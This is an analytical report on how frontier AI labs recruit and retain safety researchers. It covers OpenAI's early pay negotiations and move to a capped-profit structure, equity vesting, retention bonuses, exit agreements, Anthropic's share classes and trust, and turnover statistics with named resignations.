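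Hospitals may have behaved better in the later period because regulators and insurers had begun to publish more about the quality of care. The earlier study predicted that owners would save money where patients would not notice, and by 2010 they may have had fewer chances to do so. Outsiders still can't check most AI safety work. Customers notice if a model is slow or expensive, but not if a safety team had two weeks for tests that needed six. The reassuring hospital study is therefore a weaker guide to frontier labs than the worrying one, although neither measured whether committed staff left.

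### OpenAI's first years

OpenAI is the clearest case of an AI organisation that changed its structure while it competed for staff. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its certificate of incorporation stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain, and its launch announcement described not needing to make money as an advantage.

Rivals tried to hire OpenAI's founding team before the lab started. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* (Metz, 2016) reported that Wojciech Zaremba received offers of two or three times what he thought he was worth. Zaremba called the sums "borderline crazy" and said they made him more eager to join OpenAI.

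Emails that became exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how its leaders responded to the threat of counter-offers. Just before the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counter-offer. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, although he thought the mission was what motivated them. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each offer and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counter-offers.

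Brockman's email also listed what several people had been offered or were already earning elsewhere. The table compares these figures with OpenAI's terms. It omits the small stake the founding team also received in Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms in early 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 offer from DeepMind | $275,000 | Joined at the founding |
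| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1,250,000, a verbal offer from Facebook | $275,000 | Joined at the founding |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly shares | $275,000, open to negotiation | Joined in 2016, returned to Google in 2017 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it shares | $300,000, including target bonus | Stayed at Facebook until 2023 |

The founders gave up very different amounts of pay. Schulman gave up little or nothing in annual pay, while Zaremba accepted about a fifth of what Facebook had mentioned. Tulloch, the researcher who in 2025 first refused and then accepted a very large offer from Meta, would have had to take a cut of more than 60 percent. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about the size of the cut.

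Brockman asked whether to keep a nearly flat pay scale or let people negotiate. Musk told him to pay more and do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. OpenAI did not keep the flat scale. In *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit* (2018), Metz reported from OpenAI's tax filing that it had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times as much. Goodfellow received more than $800,000 for less than a full year. OpenAI spent roughly $11 million that year, including more than $7 million on its 52 employees.

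Ian Goodfellow had told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, and OpenAI roughly matched his old pay, but he returned to Google after about a year. In June 2017 Andrej Karpathy, another founding researcher, went to Tesla. Elon Musk ran Tesla and was OpenAI's largest donor, so he was competing for staff with a nonprofit he funded.

### The move to a for-profit arm

By 2017 computing power had become a bigger worry than salaries. OpenAI's 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* states that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise in donations. That summer and autumn the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. According to emails OpenAI has published, Musk wanted majority ownership and control, and Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could give him sole power over a very dangerous technology. The talks failed.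 Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018.

Shortly before that, Karpathy had written to Musk from Tesla that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. He thought a for-profit version might attract large investments but warned that building a product would distract from research.

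In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that the organisation needed billions of dollars for computing and for attracting and keeping talented people. Investors and employees could now receive a share of the profits up to a limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Employees would get what the post called "startup-like equity".

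As safeguards, the founders allowed only a minority of the board to hold a financial stake and barred those members from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All the partnership's investors and employees had to agree that OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial return.

For *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, Hao (2020) spent time at OpenAI and found that its move to a capped-profit structure had worried many employees. Managers wrote answers to their questions, including whether they could trust OpenAI. A new pay structure took account of how well people had absorbed the Charter. Junior staff had to understand it, and the most senior had to hold others to it. OpenAI was using pay to strengthen its culture just as it gave staff a reason to care about profits. It is hard to know whether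 this selected people who believed in the Charter or people who could talk about it convincingly.

### Necessity or drift

Defenders of the 2019 change see it as the only way to keep good researchers in an organisation with a public purpose. The 2016 emails support them to some extent. OpenAI had an unusually attractive mission and famous founders, but it still had to raise its first offers by more than half within days, and Tulloch did not join. Paying 100 people, about the size of OpenAI's staff in 2019, $1 million each would have required $100 million a year. By OpenAI's own account, donors had given it roughly $135 million in all, enough to cover that payroll for about 16 months.

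But $100 million is a small part of "billions". Most of the money was for computers, so OpenAI would have needed outside investors even if its researchers had worked for nothing. Competition over pay better explains why employees as well as investors got a share of the profits. If OpenAI had wanted only to buy computers, it could have promised investors a return and kept its staff on salaries.

That part of the change probably mattered most for its culture. From then on, a researcher could lose money by recommending that a model be delayed. The job also began to attract people who would not have considered a nonprofit, which by Schneider's reasoning would gradually change the staff even if nobody already there changed their views. Critics who call this a change of purpose can also point to Brockman's 2017 diary, an exhibit in the lawsuit, in which he asked what would take him to $1 billion.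 OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively.

Pay cannot explain every change in OpenAI's purpose. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. So the founders already expected to give up some of the openness that had helped attract staff, and at least part of their reason was safety. In the motivated-agent model, applicants who foresaw this would have asked for more money.

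The need for computing power seems enough to explain why OpenAI took investors' money, and competition for staff helps explain why its employees became part-owners. It is much harder to establish whether employee ownership made OpenAI less careful. Several senior researchers left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. This looks like the pattern Hirschman described, in which the most concerned members leave. But Anthropic also gave its staff shares, so its founders evidently did not think employee ownership was incompatible with a safety mission.

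### How far a few organisations can settle the matter

People study OpenAI's early emails because it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. A nonprofit laboratory that refused to offer shares, lost its researchers and closed would have left few documents and attracted no lawsuit. Research on microfinance is also skewed towards successes. *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations* (2021), a study of a struggling Christian lender in Zambia, notes that success stories dominate research on such lenders and that accounts of failure are extremely rare. If the successful organisations all commercialised, commercialising may have helped them succeed, or researchers may just not have looked at those that commercialised and failed.

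The surviving documents are also a biased selection. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published the emails that helped their side, and conversations about pay that nobody wrote down are lost. The emails are still better evidence than interviews given years later, because the people who wrote the emails did not know how events would turn out.

The effects of growth are the hardest to separate from the effects of pay. OpenAI's staff roughly doubled between 2016 and early 2019, and organisations that grow usually add managers, rules and people who never knew the founders. Some early employees would have disliked this even if every rival had paid badly. Baron and colleagues could control for size because they had 101 firms. This isn't possible with a single organisation, or with two Bolivian banks that also had different founders and advisers.

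The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is probably the closest example of an AI organisation that faced the same rise in pay as OpenAI and stayed a nonprofit. It has continued to publish its models openly, but it has not trained models at the frontier. Its history fits the view that OpenAI had to change to compete at the frontier, and it also shows that OpenAI could have chosen not to compete there.

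## Contracts and filings: how AI employers try to keep staff

OpenAI began giving its employees a share of its profits in 2019, and equity is now the main way frontier labs keep staff. They also pay bonuses, match donations, promise computing power and give staff a limited say in how the company runs. Some have used contracts that penalise people for leaving or for speaking afterwards.

### Vesting and the first-year wait

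Start-ups usually make a new employee wait a year before any shares vest. A quarter of a four-year grant then vests at once, and the rest vests in regular instalments. Someone with a $4 million grant who quits after 11 months therefore loses $1 million that would have vested a month later. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes this wait as a retention device that technology start-ups have relied on for decades.

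Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut new employees' wait for their first shares to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait. Elon Musk's xAI shortened its wait in summer 2025. The person who quits after 11 months could now keep about $917,000, so the change makes leaving in the first year much cheaper. OpenAI seems to have decided that recruiting mattered more than keeping first-year staff. Fidji Simo, its applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. A new safety researcher who loses the job in the fifth month for giving unwelcome advice would at least keep some shares.

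### How a rising share price ties people to a lab

Unvested shares give staff the most reason to stay when the price has risen since the grant. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each when it went public in November (Anthropic, 2026). Shibu (2025) reported in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* that in August 2025 the company was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. That would have been about $10 a share with today's number of shares.

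Suppose a researcher joined then with a $2 million grant, or 200,000 shares, that vests evenly over four years. After a year, 150,000 shares would still be unvested. Leaving would mean giving up $1.5 million at $10 a share, or $12.45 million at $83. A commercial rival would have to make up that loss, as Meta did for its recruits in 2025, before its offer was worth anything extra.

The price rise also makes the researcher richer, which should make pay matter less. The table uses the earlier formula for savings to weigh the two effects. It compares three more years at the lab, where salary and other non-share pay come to $450,000 a year, with three years at METR on $394,000. The last column shows how strongly the person would have to prefer METR's work to justify the move, measured as the pay cut they would accept for it if they had no savings.

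| Researcher's position | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Preference needed to move to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, price still $10 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | 50% pay cut |
| After one year, price $83 | $4.15 million | $12.45 million | 70% pay cut |
| After four years, price $83, with a new $2 million grant | $16.6 million | $2 million | 9% pay cut |

The rise in share price makes the researcher harder to hire away while most of the shares are unvested. Once they have vested, even a mild preference for METR is enough to make the researcher move there. The calculation ignores tax and assumes the researcher can sell vested shares, which many Anthropic employees cannot do until spring 2027.

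Keeping staff this way looks cheap in the company's accounts, which generally record only the grant's original $2 million value. Other shareholders bear the rest of the cost, since they own a smaller part of a more valuable company. Someone who joined at the listing price with the same $2 million grant would have only $1.5 million unvested after a year if the price did not move. The shares therefore give earlier recruits a much stronger reason to stay than new ones doing the same job, and they would give everyone only a weak reason if the price fell sharply.

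### Tender offers

Shares in a private company give staff less reason to stay if they can't sell them. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that OpenAI arranged for about 400 current and former employees to sell up to $10 million of shares each to the Japanese investor SoftBank. The buyer supplies the cash, so a sale like this costs the company little.

Share sales can help keep staff if only current employees may sell, because people then have to stay until the next sale to get any cash. OpenAI once set a much lower sale limit for former employees than for current ones, but it promised equal treatment in June 2024 after CNBC reported the difference. When former employees can sell on the same terms, staff no longer have that reason to stay and can more easily afford to move to a nonprofit.

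### OpenAI's retention bonuses

In August 2025, a day before it released GPT-5, OpenAI announced a one-off retention bonus for about 1,000 technical staff. According to People Matters' *OpenAI announces $Million+ retention bonuses for 1,000 employees*, the amount depended on rank and experience, and the company would pay it in quarterly instalments over two years. Software engineers would get hundreds of thousands of dollars and the most sought-after researchers up to $5 million. The Verge reported that the recipients included people working on safety.

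*OpenAI August 2025 Retention Bonus Structure*, an anonymous and unconfirmed set of notes, gives a lower top figure. It lists $300,000 for junior and senior engineers, $700,000 for the next grade and $1.5 million for the highest. It also describes the bonuses as share grants priced at a $300 billion valuation when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so that a $1.5 million grant was worth $2.5 million. Both accounts may be correct if the notes cover ordinary grades and a few star researchers got more. At $300,000 to $1.5 million each, 1,000 bonuses would cost between $300 million and $1.5 billion.

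OpenAI's top bonus of $1.5 million comes to $187,500 a quarter. That might keep someone who is almost indifferent between OpenAI and another lab, and it gives everyone a reason to put off leaving until after the next payment. OpenAI also had to pay people who would have stayed anyway. The bonus would do little to counter a Meta offer worth tens of millions. Even the top bonus adds only $750,000 a year to share-based pay that already averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune (2026).

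### Anthropic's refusal to match Meta

Anthropic chose not to answer Meta's offers one by one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told all staff in a Slack message and explained the decision on a podcast in July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it. Amodei said the company would not compromise "our principles of fairness, to respond individually to these offers" (Fortune, 2025). He thought being approached by Meta was partly luck, and that a person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because of it. He also thought a bidding war would reward only a handful of people and damage the company's culture, according to Eastern Eye.

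There is also a financial case for the policy. Suppose 100 researchers at the same level earn $1 million each, and Meta offers ten of them $10 million. Matching the ten offers would cost an extra $90 million a year and give the other 90 good reason to seek their own. Raising everyone to $10 million would cost an extra $900 million a year. If the employer refuses to match offers and staff believe it won't relent, it loses the people who leave but spends nothing more on pay, and anyone who wants to stay gains nothing by asking rivals for an offer.

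Amodei said that most of his employees had turned Meta down, and he credited the mission. He may be right, but their shares were also becoming much more valuable. Anthropic's valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025, was heading for $170 billion when Amodei spoke, and reached $1.5 trillion at the listing. An employee who expected even part of that increase could have refused a large offer for purely financial reasons. The policy would be a better test of commitment at a company whose shares were flat. The policy is also fair only in a narrow sense, because two people with the same level and the same grant can end up millions of dollars apart if one joined a year earlier.

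OpenAI awarded its bonuses by rank, so it too gave a large group a raise instead of paying only those with outside offers.

### Matched donations

Matching donations of shares appeals to employees who would give money away anyway. Anthropic matched its early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. It later reduced the match for new recruits to one to one, on up to a quarter of their shares.

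Suppose an early employee has $1 million in unvested shares and has promised half to charity. If the shares vest, the employee keeps $500,000 and charities receive $2 million. An employee who leaves before then loses the chance to direct a total of $2.5 million, assuming the match covers only shares that vest. Under the later terms, the total is $1.25 million. The match therefore gives the most altruistic employees the strongest reason to stay, which no ordinary bonus does. It has the opposite effect on people who think AI safety is no longer short of money.

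Shareholders pay for Anthropic's giving. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with its giving. Separately, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has put 846.8 million shares into its public benefit fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

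### Research freedom, models and computing power

The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a quarter of their pay to work where they could publish, so a lab that lets safety researchers publish should be able to keep some of them for less. Safety papers also carry less commercial risk for a lab than papers in most other areas, because rivals gain little commercially from, for example, a new test for deception. But safety papers can still embarrass the company or reveal how it trains its models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI work. Researchers who joined for an academic style of work would value their jobs less after a change like that, even at the same salary.

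Access to unreleased models is harder for other employers to copy. Someone inside a lab can examine a model during training, change the training and see the results. An outside evaluator usually works with a finished model, for a limited time and on the lab's terms. A researcher who mainly wants to study how dangerous behaviour develops might therefore be better off at the lab, even if a nonprofit matched its pay.

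Labs can also promise computing power, but staff have more trouble enforcing that promise than a share grant, which is a written contract that states a number. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing several people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. A lab can't use the safety team's computing power for training or for customers, so it gives up more by keeping the promise as its business grows.

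### Votes and trustees at Anthropic

Hirschman's alternative to leaving was voice, which means trying to change an organization from within, and several labs have legal structures that could support it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. A safety researcher can cite this duty when arguing with managers, but it gives the researcher no power over them.

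Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Existing trustees choose new ones, who serve renewable one-year terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the five trustee seats was empty when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

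The October filing also created shares for employees that carry a vote but no money.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
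| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the Class E vote covers specified protections in the company's structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is a change from the company's earlier charter. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in that charter that let other shareholders overrule the Trust, and presumed that any such power lay in the Trust's unpublished agreement.

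The employees' vote could protect the Trust, because founders would need staff support to overrule it. But employees could equally vote with the founders, since both groups would have money at stake if the trustees' directors blocked a profitable model. OpenAI's staff used their leverage in 2023 to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed, and Anthropic's might side with the founders too. Safety researchers are only a small part of the workforce that votes.

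None of this lets staff stop a release. The Trust has no authority over daily management. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that required the company to leave such a decision to the board. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe still has to persuade a manager. Class E shares are most likely to keep people who care about the company's long-term structure and trust those who run it.

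### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove every director, so employees who own shares do not choose the board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which is a clearer veto than any in Anthropic's prospectus.

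Staff can use the committee only indirectly. An internal advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. A worried researcher would need the committee to hear of the problem and disagree with the chief executive. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as a director. He observes the company's board without a vote. Researchers may more readily trust a body that includes someone who has done their job. But many directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

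### Exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to reveal that they had made the promise, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May of that year. Those who refused could lose vested shares, but at least one safety researcher refused anyway.

This clause put pay that employees had already earned at risk, whereas vesting normally puts only future pay at risk. For many employees, that past pay was most of what they owned. In the example above, the researcher who left after a year would have had to choose between $4.15 million and the right to criticise the company. OpenAI could also threaten to exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell.

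Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

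The clause probably did not help with retention, since someone determined to go could sign and leave. It also kept current staff from hearing what former colleagues thought of the company, which they needed to know to judge whether the mission was still worth a pay cut. Anthropic said in mid-2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise it, though it had never tied them to vested shares, and that it was removing them. Since 2026, Californian law has protected lab employees who handle severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

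### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. California does not enforce such clauses, but English courts will if the terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had bound some of its British staff for six months and some senior researchers for a year, often on full pay.

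Google may therefore pay a researcher on $1 million a year that full amount to do no work. In return, the person's knowledge of its models is out of date by the time a rival can use it. The clause mostly deters people who want to go to another frontier lab, since a year away from a fast-moving field could damage a career. A government institute or a nonprofit evaluator may not count as a competitor, and the clause would then make those employers relatively more attractive. The clause could also put off recruits, just as a ban on joining banks would put off young regulators in Bond and Glode's model.

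### Do shares bias safety researchers?

Critics of equity pay argue that people who decide whether a model is safe should not lose money when they say no. A researcher with 200,000 Anthropic shares at $83 holds $16.6 million. If recommending a delay lowered the price by 5 percent, that researcher would lose $830,000, nearly two years of other pay. Few individual recommendations would move the price that much, but a researcher can feel that the company's success is their own without calculating anything. Auditors in the United States may not own shares in companies they audit, for much the same reason. Anthropic evidently accepts the principle for its trustees, since it requires them to have no financial interest in the company.

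Defenders of giving safety staff shares reply that much of the most important safety work can only be done inside a lab. Insiders see a model before release and can change it, and colleagues may listen more to someone who shares the company's risks than to a paid critic. If labs gave shares only to the people who build models, safety staff would earn far less than their colleagues and have no shareholder votes. Some people have suggested giving current and former employees more votes than large investors, on the grounds that employees care about both safety and profit. Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone with $10 million can afford to lose their job.

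The reply makes a good case for access but a weaker one for shares. A lab could give safety researchers the same models and computing power while paying them in cash. The argument about wealth applies only to vested shares that the researcher has sold. Unvested shares have the opposite effect, because a researcher who is dismissed loses them. Donating shares does not fully solve the problem either. Someone who has promised $5 million in shares to AI safety charities still wants the price to rise, and may more easily excuse a risky decision because the money will do good.

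To address the objection, a lab could let safety staff sell their shares early, or pay those who approve releases a fixed sum instead of shares. This would cost about as much as the shares do now, but in cash, and a rising share price would no longer help the lab keep these staff cheaply. Nobody has compared the judgements of safety researchers with and without shares, so the size of the bias is unknown.

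### Pay at safety nonprofits

Outside evaluators avoid this conflict but have to keep staff without offering equity. METR has already raised its salaries to roughly match the cash part of a lab's pay. Replacing the shares as well, at Anthropic's average of $830,000 per person a year, would cost about $25 million annually for a staff of 30. Large donors could afford that for one organisation. American nonprofits also owe a 21 percent federal tax on pay above $1 million a year, so matching a star researcher's pay would cost them more than it costs a lab.

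Funders have mostly spent on bringing people into the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants for AI safety, has offered PhD students $40,000 a year and postdoctoral researchers $80,000. These sums help someone choosing between academic subjects but do little for an experienced researcher with an offer from a lab.

Anthropic's new wealth could change this. One percent of the shares in its public benefit fund, about $700 million at the listing price, would cover METR's $25 million a year for 28 years. But an evaluator that relied on this money would have a financial interest in the share price of a company it tests, which is the conflict that independent evaluators exist to avoid. Selling the shares before making grants, and letting someone outside Anthropic choose the recipients, would weaken that link.

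Nonprofits can also imitate vesting by promising cash to staff who stay. Promising $500,000 to each person who stays for four years would cost a 30-person organisation at most $15 million. It would give staff a reason to finish long projects, and the payment would be the same whether the labs' share prices rose or fell.

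## Departures, retention rates and job moves in AI safety

Frontier labs rarely publish how many employees leave, and none seems to publish a separate figure for safety researchers. Two firms have estimated the labs' overall staff turnover. Public information about safety researchers' departures comes mostly from people who left and explained why.

### Retention rates from online profiles

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. The British firm Zeki Data instead counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

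| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent loss per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. Its rates don't distinguish layoffs from resignations. That probably matters most for Meta, which laid off about 21,000 people between late 2022 and mid-2023. Meta's figure also covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately.

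The two-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind means very little. The report came out in May 2025, so Anthropic's two-year retention rate can only cover people who joined by May 2023, when the company was about two years old and still small. If that group had 150 people, four more departures would have put Anthropic behind Google DeepMind. OpenAI's rate is far enough below both that chance is less likely to explain the difference.

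Anthropic's rate is also close to that of engineers at big technology companies. The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), puts their turnover at 12 such companies at about 9 percent a year, slightly below the 11 percent that Anthropic's figure implies. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because new recruits tend to leave more often than long-serving staff. The 2026 edition gives no new retention rates for individual labs, so the published ones predate Meta's offers, OpenAI's retention bonuses and Anthropic's stock-market listing.

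SignalFire's most quoted finding is that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. If these are ratios of the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect the sizes of the companies. Suppose 80 of OpenAI's 3,000 engineers moved to Anthropic in a year and 10 of Anthropic's 600 moved to OpenAI. Eight times as many people would have gone to Anthropic, but an OpenAI engineer would have been only 1.6 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

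### Why the rates can't measure commitment

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of Anthropic's models with developers. Rising share prices and matched donations could also have kept people there, even if the safety mission had no effect.

Google DeepMind kept nearly as many recruits as Anthropic, even though its parent's shares were already public and had much less room to multiply in value. But it also used non-compete clauses. OpenAI's shares were rising fast too, so share prices alone probably don't explain why it lost more people. Money didn't keep everyone there. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and $20 million or more in extra equity to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's new company.

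Recruits' motives may also have changed since SignalFire collected its data. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a source who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Such people are as likely to stay as committed ones while their shares are rising in value.

A lab could partly separate these effects by using its own records to compare safety researchers with engineers who joined in the same month, at the same level and with the same share grant. Both groups would have gained equally from the share price, so a difference in how long they stayed would be better evidence of how the work itself affects retention.

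Company-wide retention rates can also hide heavy losses in a small safety team. Suppose a lab recruits 1,000 people, 50 of them safety researchers, and 80 percent of the others stay for two years. If only half of the safety researchers stay that long, the company-wide rate is still 78.5 percent.

### Hires and departures at Google DeepMind

Zeki's ratios depend on hiring as well as departures. Two labs with 1,000 researchers each could both lose 100 in a year. If one hired 200 people and the other 1,500, their ratios would be 2 and 15, even though their staff were equally likely to leave. OODA Loop reports a related caution from SignalFire against expecting established companies to grow as fast as young ones.

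Nolan's article on Google DeepMind also gives growth rates, which allow a rough correction to the ratios of hires to departures. Research and engineering staff grew by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. At 22 hires per departure, Anthropic's growth implies that it lost about 7 people a year for every 100 it had at the start. OpenAI's growth and ratio imply a loss of about 21. Anthropic therefore seems to lose a smaller share of its staff, but the difference is closer to threefold than the fourfold gap between the ratios. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates and the ratios may cover different years.

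Comparing Google DeepMind with itself over time is more informative. In the second quarter of 2023, the lab hired about 12 people for every one who left, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki compiled its data in August, so the latest figure covers only part of the quarter, and several famous researchers left together that month to found a start-up. Even so, timing alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

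Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Concern about safety was probably not the main motive, since nearly as many chose Meta as Anthropic. Five current and former employees attributed the departures to a mix of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

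A different mission, open-ended science, seems to have mattered more. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the losses coincided with stricter rules on publishing, and one former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products. The AlphaFold2 paper, on predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the lab. These people joined to do open-ended science, and the lab changed after they arrived, much as the Silicon Valley firms in Baron and colleagues' study did.

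Zeki covers 20,900 people at ten companies, far more than any count of safety researchers. But it groups them by job title and technical speciality, and the specialities named in Nolan's article, such as robotics and computer vision, do not include safety.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2023 and 2024

The closest figure to a departure rate for safety researchers comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of its safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August 2024, whereas OpenAI lost only a third of its recruits overall over two full years. The exact share is uncertain because the group was small and "safety-focused" has no fixed definition, but these staff clearly left much faster than their colleagues.

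The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* names some of the researchers who left. Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders resigned. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks of confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner has disputed this account. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security.

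None of the public explanations for the resignations was about pay. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but was not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He also risked losing shares he had already earned by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so a raise is unlikely to have kept him.

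Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024. He had written in 2019 that OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. He came to accept the for-profit arm, partly because so many colleagues shared his concerns. By the time he left, many of the most safety-minded staff had already gone. The mission can therefore become a weaker reason to stay when colleagues leave, even if the employer's stated purpose and the researcher's own beliefs stay the same.

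Several of those who left continued to work on safety elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, also joined Anthropic but left for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within about six months.

### Resignations in 2026

Anthropic has since lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say why he was leaving. His letter could describe a conflict with the company or a wider unease about how people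 live up to their values.

In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years as a researcher, for a much more specific reason. KFGO, an American radio station, reports that Hitzig had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which might be used to manipulate users. An employer could have kept someone with that objection by changing one product decision.

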